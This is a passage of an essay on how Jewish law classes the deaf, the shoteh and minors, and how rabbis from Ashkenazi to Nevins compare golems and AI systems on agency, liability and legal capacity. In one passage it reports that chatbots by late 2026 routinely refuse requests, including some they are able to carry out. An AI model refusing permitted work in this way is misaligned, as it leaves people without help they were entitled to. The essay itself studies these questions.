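Weiss's argument meets this objection better than the linguistic one because it does not require anyone to call signing speech. Weiss argues that the rabbis made one rule for the whole class, without exceptions for a few sharp men, because most of its members had no way to develop their understanding. Now that most deaf people do understand, the rule for the class should change. David applies the same reasoning to Krochmal's refusal to distinguish between one deaf man and another. He suggests that if almost all deaf people can communicate, rabbis should presume that all are competent except the few who cannot. The Talmud does not say that its rule depends on what most deaf people are like, so Weiss and David have to infer this. But the inference explains why the rabbis said that the cheresh lacks da'at and still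 refused an order from a man they could see was sharp.

### What deaf Jews have asked for

Deaf people often ask more practical questions. An Israeli institute for the advancement of deaf people asked Tzohar's rabbis whether a father and a priest may converse in sign language when the father redeems his firstborn son. It also asked whether a synagogue may set up a mirror facing the prayer leader so that a deaf worshipper can see the leader's lips.

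Alexis Kashar and Naomi Brunnlehrman, leaders of the Jewish Deaf Resource Center in the United States, helped Barmash with her responsum. In *A Clearly Articulated Message* (Jewish Exponent, 2011), they welcomed it as a historic step but stressed that deaf people cannot take part in a service they cannot follow. They asked for live captions and interpreters who know the liturgy, and acknowledged that many organisations worry about the cost. Without this help, they wrote, deaf parents have few Jewish memories to share with their children, most of whom can hear.

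David writes that the old classification hurts educated deaf people because they find that only Jewish law ranks them with children and the shoteh. A child knows that he will outgrow this status, and a shoteh may not notice it.

Some deaf people have faced hostility from their families for signing. Micha Koitni, who was born deaf into an ultra-Orthodox family in Israel, first saw sign language on a bus, after he had left his yeshiva. Birnberg reports in *Living between worlds* that Koitni's parents told him not to use his hands, and asked whether he wanted to communicate "like a mime or like a normal person". Koitni does speak, which would have given him full legal capacity under Halberstam's ruling, but his partner says that people who hear him often assume he has an intellectual disability.

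## Comparing artificial beings with the three classes

Strangers who hear Micha Koitni speak tend to underestimate his mind. With chatbots, the worry is that people may overestimate them, because they speak fluently and people disagree about whether they understand anything. Halakhic writers who discuss chatbots usually begin with a Talmudic story about an artificial man who could not speak.

### The man Rava made

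In tractate Sanhedrin, Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no reply. Rabbi Zeira concludes that a colleague made the man and tells the man, "Return to your dust" (translation from Sefaria's topic page *Robot*). Later writers call such a being a golem, and many hold that Rava used *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Formation", a work of early Jewish mysticism.

Zvi Ashkenazi (1656–1718), whose ancestor Elijah of Chelm was said to have made a golem, asked in *Chakham Tzvi 93* whether a golem could be one of the ten men in a minyan. The Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, and the works of the righteous are their offspring, so a righteous man's golem might count as an Israelite. But Rabbi Zeira destroyed Rava's golem, and Ashkenazi thought Zeira would have kept it if it could have completed a minyan, so he concluded that a golem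 does not count. He also held that destroying it was not murder, because he read Genesis 9:6 as covering only a human being formed inside another.

The argument from usefulness depends on that reading of the verse. A cheresh cannot complete a minyan either, yet Rabbi Zeira would not have been allowed to return him to dust. For Ashkenazi, the golem lacked protection because no woman had given birth to it, regardless of its silence or intelligence. Jewish Link (2025) calls his reasoning "hardly rigorous" because it draws law from stories that nobody has to take literally. The criticism is fair, but rabbis have been answering his question ever since.

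His son Jacob Emden, who also defended the Cleves divorce, was one of the first to answer. According to Biberfeld's *A Made Man* (2020), Emden argued that a golem cannot rank above a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor. He reasoned that a golem certainly does not count towards a minyan, because these three do not count even though they are human.

Emden raised a difficulty in a passage of his responsum (*She'elat Ya'avetz* 2:82) that Yitzhak Grossman (2024) translates in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*. Rava had sent the golem on an errand, so it could apparently hear. Someone who hears but does not speak is not a cheresh under the Mishnah's definition and has full legal capacity, so the golem might rank above all three classes.

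Emden replied that the golem "had no intelligence at all". If it had been able to hear, he wrote, it would also have been able to speak. It only followed gestures, like a dog trained to fetch things.

Krochmal's correspondent had made the same argument for a real man when he tried to classify the deaf tailor as a mute person who hears. Krochmal could answer that the tailor was deaf, but Emden had no such fact to rely on. His claim that hearing brings speech is doubtful because the law recognises people who hear but do not speak. Tzadok Hakohen of Lublin, a nineteenth-century Hasidic master, challenged Emden on this point. Following gestures is also poor evidence of having no more than a dog's mind, since the tailor in Cracow ran a business and fought lawsuits by gesture.

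Emden may still have been right about the golem, since running an errand requires very little understanding. But one unanswered greeting is weak evidence that a being has no understanding. His comparison also puts the golem below the three classes. He used them as a minimum that even a golem's defenders could not claim it exceeded.

### Two kinds of silence

Other commentators treated speech as the mark of a human soul, which forced some of them to explain their view of deaf people. Samuel Eidels, a Polish commentator who died in 1631, wrote that Rava could not create the higher soul, "which is the speech", and could give his creature only the life that animals have. The mystic Moses Cordovero had already called it preposterous that a person could bring a soul down into such a body.

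Gershon Henoch Leiner of Radzyn, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, thought that a perfectly righteous person could make a genuine man. In his view, Rava was not quite righteous enough, so his golem lacked the power of speech. It was therefore a beast in human form, and Rabbi Zeira was allowed to kill it. In a note, Grossman reports how Leiner distinguished deaf people from the golem. The golem had no capacity for speech, whereas a deaf person who does not speak has the capacity but cannot use it, as if, in the Talmud's phrase, "his mouth hurts him".

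This is close to Hildesheimer's idea of a hidden treasure, and it is right about deaf people, but nobody could learn it by watching two silent figures. Leiner knew that the deaf man had an unused capacity because he knew that the man was human, which he had not inferred from the man's abilities.

Tzadok held that the golem's muteness mattered less than a deaf person's, and gave it the status of a non-Jew. He supported this by claiming that non-Jews' talk is not true speech but something like "the chirping of birds". The theory is insulting, and it shows the danger of deciding in advance what kind of soul a speaker has, since this allowed Tzadok to dismiss perfectly good conversation.

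Avraham Yeshayah Karelitz, a leading twentieth-century authority known as the Hazon Ish, wrote that a being made through *Sefer Yetzirah* seems to lack all the rights of a Jew, and probably those of a human being too. A cheresh, by contrast, has the protections of a person even though he is not obligated to keep the commandments.

Talking machines make it hard to keep speech as the test. *From Golems to AI*, an answer on the Hasidic website Chabad.org, points out that parrots talk and some people cannot. Many writers therefore take "speaker", the traditional Hebrew term for a human being, to mean a being with intelligence. Some have concluded that an intelligent golem that spoke could perhaps count towards a minyan. Others reply that the rabbis meant moral intelligence, or free will. *From Golems to AI* itself follows Sholom Dovber of Lubavitch, who taught that human speech comes from the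 essence of the soul, and concludes that AI cannot replicate this.

A sceptic could object that the requirement changes whenever something meets it. Something similar happened to deaf people, who needed clearer speech in 1985 than in 1861. Changing the requirement is easier to justify for machines. Speech was a useful sign because every known speaker was human, and that is no longer true. But a test for a soul cannot replace it, because no court can examine a machine, or a person, for one.

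### A child and a monkey with a jug

The law of handwashing allows a direct comparison between the three classes and a non-human that does the same job. Before eating bread, Jews wash their hands with water that someone pours from a vessel. According to an early opinion, which Maimonides followed, anyone may pour the water, including a cheresh, a shoteh, a minor and even a monkey.

Abraham ben David of Posquières objected to letting a monkey pour the water for handwashing. He wrote in *Hasagot HaRa'avad on Mishneh Torah, Blessings 6:13* (Hebrew text, Sefaria) that the water must come from a person's force, and asked how a monkey could have the legal standing of a person. He used the rule about children who hollow out nuts to argue that the cheresh, the shoteh and the minor "have" deeds, but the monkey has nothing.

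Joel Sirkis, a Polish authority who died in 1640, reviewed the later dispute over whether a monkey or a small child may pour water for handwashing in *Bach, Orach Chayim 159:12* (Sefaria). Caro inclined towards accepting the monkey, and was even readier to accept small children. Isserles advised people to avoid both a monkey and a child under six, since so young a child has no intention either. Rashi had likewise ruled in a responsum against water poured by a child of four or five. Sirkis explained that the code he was commenting on allows any child but not a monkey because a child, though lacking intention now, belongs to a kind of being that comes to have it.

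That answer works for the child but not for the shoteh, who may never acquire intention and whose pouring is also valid under the code. Abraham ben David's explanation covers both, because what a shoteh does is a human deed whatever his state of mind. On this view, a robot's pouring would count no more than the monkey's, however precise or clever the robot was.

The same question arises for slaughter. *From Golems to AI* reports that Tzvi Hirsh Shapiro of Munkacs (1850–1913) considered whether meat is kosher if a golem slaughtered the animal. Shapiro inferred that a golem might be partly human, because Ashkenazi had needed a verse to show that killing one is not murder. He could not decide the question by intelligence, because slaughter by a shoteh is valid if others watch, while slaughter by a skilled gentile is not.

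### Nevins on machines as agents

The fullest halakhic treatment of AI is a responsum by Daniel Nevins (2019), *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*. The law committee of Conservative Judaism approved it on 19 June 2019 by eighteen votes to none, with Barmash among those in favor. Nevins, one of the rabbis who had called a Torah reading in sign language a translation, asked whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath; whether ethical principles from halakha should guide machines that make life-or-death decisions; and whether a robot could perform a mitzvah or count as a person, or even as a Jew.

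Nevins began with agency, because a machine acts for somebody. The *Tur*, the fourteenth-century code on which Caro modelled his own, requires an agent to be bound by at least some of the commandments and to have da'at. Women and slaves meet both conditions, while the three classes lack da'at. A gentile cannot be a Jew's agent in ritual matters, but gentiles can act for one another, so a twentieth-century commentator whom Nevins cites warned against equating gentiles with people who cannot understand the task.

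A machine fails the first condition and, unless it understands what it is doing, the second as well. It can still be useful, as an animal can. On the Sabbath a Jew may walk only a limited distance from home, but he can extend the limit in one direction by having food placed there beforehand. According to the Talmud, if he sends the food with an elephant or a monkey, the delivery is not valid by itself, but it is valid if a competent person is waiting to receive the food. Rav Hisda added that the sender must stand and watch, in case the animal never arrives.

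Later rabbis called such a step "the act of a monkey" and used the idea to justify sending a get by post to an agent who hands it to the wife. Schick used similar words to dismiss the writing of people born deaf, but in the law of agency the phrase is harmless because it describes a step that needs no mind. Nevins inferred that something non-human may perhaps do the middle part of an act if a person bound by the commandment begins and completes it.

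This would let a robot carry a get but not deliver it. It is less clear whether a machine could write one. Rav Huna preferred a supervised child to a competent gentile because the child follows the adult's purpose, while the gentile has his own. That reasoning would make an obedient machine a good scribe. But the Tosafists thought the child must keep the couple in mind as he writes, so on their view a machine would have to understand whom the document is for.

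For liability, Nevins used the Talmud's discussion of the thief whose courtyard "steals" an animal. In a passage reprinted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025), he wrote that punishing a self-driving car for murder would be as absurd as punishing the courtyard. In the Talmud, Ravina held the sender liable when the agent is not bound by the law, and Rav Samma when the agent could not have refused. Nevins thought both descriptions fit a machine. He compared it to a tool, or perhaps to an animal, whose owner's degree of responsibility depends on how the animal usually behaves. In either case, he concluded, the person who set the machine to work remains liable.

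Nevins wrote in 2019 that machines cannot set independent goals or refuse orders within their operating limits. These two reasons have not held up equally well. By late 2026 chatbots routinely refuse requests, including some they are able to carry out. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, describes AI agents that browse the internet, make purchases and book travel with little human oversight, so they choose many intermediate steps themselves. A machine that declines to help with a theft looks less like a courtyard than the machines Nevins considered.

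A machine that can refuse instructions may still not pass Rav Samma's test, since a guard dog also refuses meat from strangers. The Tosafists compared even a human watchman to a courtyard if he did not know that the ox he was fetching belonged to someone else. To refuse in the relevant sense, an agent must know what it is refusing, so the result depends on whether the machine understands.

Ravina's reason does not depend on ability. A machine would not become bound by the Sabbath by growing more capable, just as a gentile is not bound by it however intelligent he is. If Nevins had relied on this reason alone, no advance in AI would have threatened his conclusion.

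Nevins foresaw part of the problem and worried that machines were gaining autonomy before moral sensitivity. He borrowed a scale from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on teaching robots right from wrong. An aircraft's autopilot has great autonomy but no sensitivity to moral questions beyond the limits its designers built in. Some systems might come to assess the moral significance of their own actions, but full moral agency was "not possible today". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the responsum, Nevins wrote that a human must remain responsible, especially for matters of life and death, and that the boundary between human and artificial life must be maintained.

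### Bodies and blame

Nevins returned to agency in the first chapter of his book *Torah and Technology* (2024), and again in the summer of 2025, when companies were selling AI agents. In *Chukat 5785*, a commentary on the weekly Torah reading, Nevins (2025) quotes the mishnah about a man who sends fire with a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor. He then asks what consequences an AI could suffer for its actions, and lists shame, fines, corporal punishment and execution. He concludes that people should not give machines autonomous power to act in the world if the machines act without effective oversight and cannot be held responsible.

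The mishnah is an uncomfortable source for Nevins because no court can make the man who sent the fire pay. If a court treated an AI agent as a minor, its owner might escape liability, leaving the victim with nobody to sue. Nevins's warning makes sense as a response to that gap. A court could narrow the gap by following Maimonides, who made the sender pay if he handed over a flame and exempted him only for a coal. Under that rule, someone who releases an already dangerous system would be liable, because releasing it is like handing over a flame.

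Nevins also argues that mortality may be the essence of being a person, and that only someone with a body can make moral decisions responsibly. The three classes show that a body is not enough, since a small child can be hurt, become ritually impure and die, yet no court holds him responsible for anything. It is also not obvious that a body is necessary. A body gives a judge something to punish and gives most people their first reasons to care about harm, but neither is the same as knowing that an act is wrong.

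Nevins holds that having a body makes people answerable for their actions. The medieval philosopher Gersonides held almost the opposite view, since he thought the body explains why people do wrong. As Grossman explains, Gersonides considered free will inseparable from intelligence. He believed that bodiless intelligences move the heavenly spheres, and that they choose freely but always choose the good because they have no matter to pull them the other way. On this view, a truly intelligent machine would have free will. Grossman leaves open whether it would also have human urges, since it would be made of ordinary matter.

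The body clearly matters for protection. Damages for injury or humiliation, which halakha awards even to children, make sense for a being that can be hurt. Nobody has shown that present AI systems can be hurt, and their ability to describe pain does not settle the question, since they learned the descriptions from people.

### Object, ox or fire

Few halakhic writers of 2025 and 2026 compare AI with a minor, a shoteh or a cheresh. Nevins comes closest, but he mentions the three only in a quotation about fire. Most writers instead compare AI with a golem or with something not human at all.

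An essay in Jewish Vues criticizes Jewish discussion of AI for beginning, and often ending, with the golem. Another essay there, *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster*, applies to chatbots four ways of classifying a golem taken from J. David Bleich, an American authority on Jewish law: as a Jew, a non-Jew, an animal or an inanimate object. It rejects both human categories because no human being has ever existed only through a screen, and the animal category because a chatbot does not move and has no biological life. It therefore classifies a chatbot as an object, so destroying one is not murder, although it may be wasteful and cost the owner money.

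The conclusion is more plausible than these reasons for it. A robot that runs a language model has a body and moves, but it would be strange if putting a program in a robot raised its legal status.

If AI is classed as an object, its owner is generally exempt from paying for damage it causes indirectly. The owner would owe nothing, for example, if a chatbot revealed the recipe for Coca-Cola. To address this problem, Jewish Vues cites a ruling by Asher Weiss about a man who wrote cheques that bounced. Some medieval authorities held that courts enforce payment for indirect damage once it becomes common. Weiss argued that a modern economy could not function otherwise, because most damage in it is indirect. By the same reasoning, the owner of an AI system should pay for damage that is typical and foreseeable.

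Jewish Vues also compares AI to a gun. The manufacturer may be responsible if the gun malfunctions, but the person who fires it is responsible for the shot. The comparison suits a user who asks for something harmful and gets it. It suits an AI agent less well, because the agent chooses how to carry out a request, and a user who asks for a cheap flight does not intend any harm.

Sefaria's lesson plan *AI and Halachah* divides a class into three groups, which argue that AI is like a pit, an ox or a fire. The pit is in its owner's control, the ox is somewhat unpredictable and the fire is completely unpredictable. The plan likens an unsafe model or dataset to a pit that others may fall into. The ox seems the best match for an AI agent because it acts by itself but its owner still pays for the damage. He owes more if the ox has a record of causing harm, so a court would have a reason to ask how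 often the AI system had gone wrong.

All these comparisons have one practical advantage over the comparison with the three classes: somebody has to pay for the damage. If courts excused a company's product from damages, as the rabbis excused the three classes, they would protect only the company.

### Can a machine give a ruling?

The division between the formal and the factual approach reappears when writers ask whether AI may answer halakhic questions. Michael Avraham, in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, written within months of ChatGPT's release, saw no objection in principle. He argued that present-day rabbis have no formal authority and that people rely on them for their expertise, which a machine could also acquire. He suggested giving a machine the rabbinical examinations and having scholars assess its rulings.

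Avraham considers what deaf people can actually do, as he does with machines. In *A Wise Deaf Person*, he says that the old law no longer holds because teachers can now help deaf people to speak and understand.

Avraham quotes Yaakov Ariel as saying that a computer cannot issue rulings because its reason, however sophisticated, is not human reason. Ariel had also declined to treat signing as speech, because people usually talk aloud. Avraham also reports Menashe Klein's view that a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake is better than one checked by a computer that made none. Avraham calls this absurd, and it is if the aim is a correct scroll. Klein's preference makes sense only if he valued the checking as a human act. Klein also insisted on saving a lifelong shoteh and would count a deaf man with halting speech in a minyan.

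Expertise does not require da'at. A reference book can be correct about the law without having the legal capacity to marry. Avraham's argument would therefore allow machines to answer questions of Jewish law, as a rabbi does, but it does not settle how their legal capacity compares with that of the three classes.

A comment on Nevins in Scribe Quarterly calls for rabbis to help train any chatbot that guides people in Jewish law, and for an identifiable human to be responsible for its advice. The rabbi's role would then be roughly that of the adult who oversees a child writing a get, except that the rabbi would not be present when the chatbot gives its advice.

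### Claims that have dated

Predictions about what machines cannot do have often been wrong in this literature. In the 1960s, Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and computer scientist, stated firmly in his essay *Religion and the Robot* that the computers then in use could not think. He deliberately limited the claim to those computers, and he considered birth, human form and intelligence as possible tests of humanity.

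In 2014 a third of a panel of judges mistook a chatbot for a human. It had been presented as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. Times of Israel's *Are you ready for robot prayer quorums?* quoted a rabbi who thought that a self-aware AI made by a Jew would probably count as a Jew. Chatbots of late 2026 are fluent enough to do without such a persona, but communities still do not count them in prayer quorums.

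Yuval Cherlow, an Israeli rabbi who writes on ethics, said in 2017 that artificial intelligence equal to human intelligence "will never be created", and called this the accepted religious position. Grossman shows that there were other religious positions. Menahem Meiri, a thirteenth-century scholar in Provence, wrote that making creatures by natural means is not sorcery, since books of natural science describe it as possible. Asher Weiss, who gave deaf signers full standing, found Meiri's remark baffling. Weiss accepts that the Talmud's sages made living things by mystical means, but denies that people can make them by natural means.

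Nevins wrote in 2019 that there had been little progress in getting machines to understand meaning. This no longer describes what machines can do with language. They can explain jokes, follow vague instructions and identify mistaken assumptions in questions. People still dispute whether machines understand as a person does, but later writers mostly cannot cite the kind of plain failures available to Nevins.

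### Schick's doubt and Hildesheimer's reply

Schick suspected that a deaf pupil's words expressed only his teacher's mind. This suspicion fits a language model much better than it fit the pupil, because developers train a model on a huge amount of human writing so that it learns to continue a text as people would. If imitation alone can ever produce fluent speech, one would expect it to do so in a language model.

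Hildesheimer replied by citing what the pupils could do, above all the one who wrote for newspapers. A language model can write newspaper articles too, and it can answer a reworded question, object to a false statement and discuss an event that happened after its training if someone describes it. Auerbach remarked that some deaf people were better educated than their teachers, and a model knows more than any single writer it learned from. Anyone who accepts such evidence for the pupil has to explain why it counts for less in the case of a machine.

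Good answers are weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a pupil, partly because the model has learned from far more examples. A school in Vienna could drill its pupils in a few hundred exchanges, so a stranger's questions soon went beyond what they had practiced. A model has learned from millions of people's questions and answers, including many written to test understanding, so it is much harder to find a question it wasn't prepared for. Its answers are still some evidence, since a model that handles enough new problems must be doing more than repeating old answers. But it may still lack da'at, which includes intending to perform the act.

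The other reason is that observers already knew deaf pupils were human beings whose ears did not work. The pupils had parents and brothers who understood speech, and they had shown wants, fears and plans before they learned a word. The articles confirmed what anyone should have expected. Hildesheimer could speak of a hidden treasure because he had good reason to think that something was there to find. Nobody has a comparable reason with a machine, so the same articles would be the only evidence.

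The rabbis' tests for deaf people assume that the candidate is human. Halberstam asked only that the graduates speak a little, and Feinstein that most people understand them easily. A voice assistant meets both standards better than many deaf people do. Auerbach would consider anyone with a child's intelligence bound by the commandments if they know that God gave the Torah and that people obey it, and a chatbot can explain this. None of these rabbis would have accepted a machine, because they were asking which human beings belong in a class.

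That assumption is easy to defend as law, but it is a less satisfying answer to someone who asks whether a machine could ever deserve better treatment, since the rabbis who ranked the cheresh with the shoteh also thought the matter obvious. The cases differ in who is harmed by a mistake. Krochmal's mistake, if it was one, harmed a tailor and his wife. If courts credit a machine with da'at it does not have, whoever it injures bears the loss while its owner blames the machine. If a machine could suffer and people ignored its suffering, the machine would be harmed, but that question concerns protection, which halakha gives even to a newborn who understands nothing and cannot speak.

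Deaf people have cause to dislike the comparison, and some are still waiting for an answer about their own legal capacity. In January 2026, Uri Bezalel Fischer, an Israeli rabbi, described a twenty-year-old man who neither hears nor speaks, and whose father had brought him along when the family applied to convert to Judaism. The father communicates with him a little in sign language. Fischer had to consider whether the young man was legally like a shoteh and whether a shoteh can convert at all. A good first step toward learning what this man understands would be to find him a sign language teacher, whereas it is hard even to say what would settle whether a machine understands.
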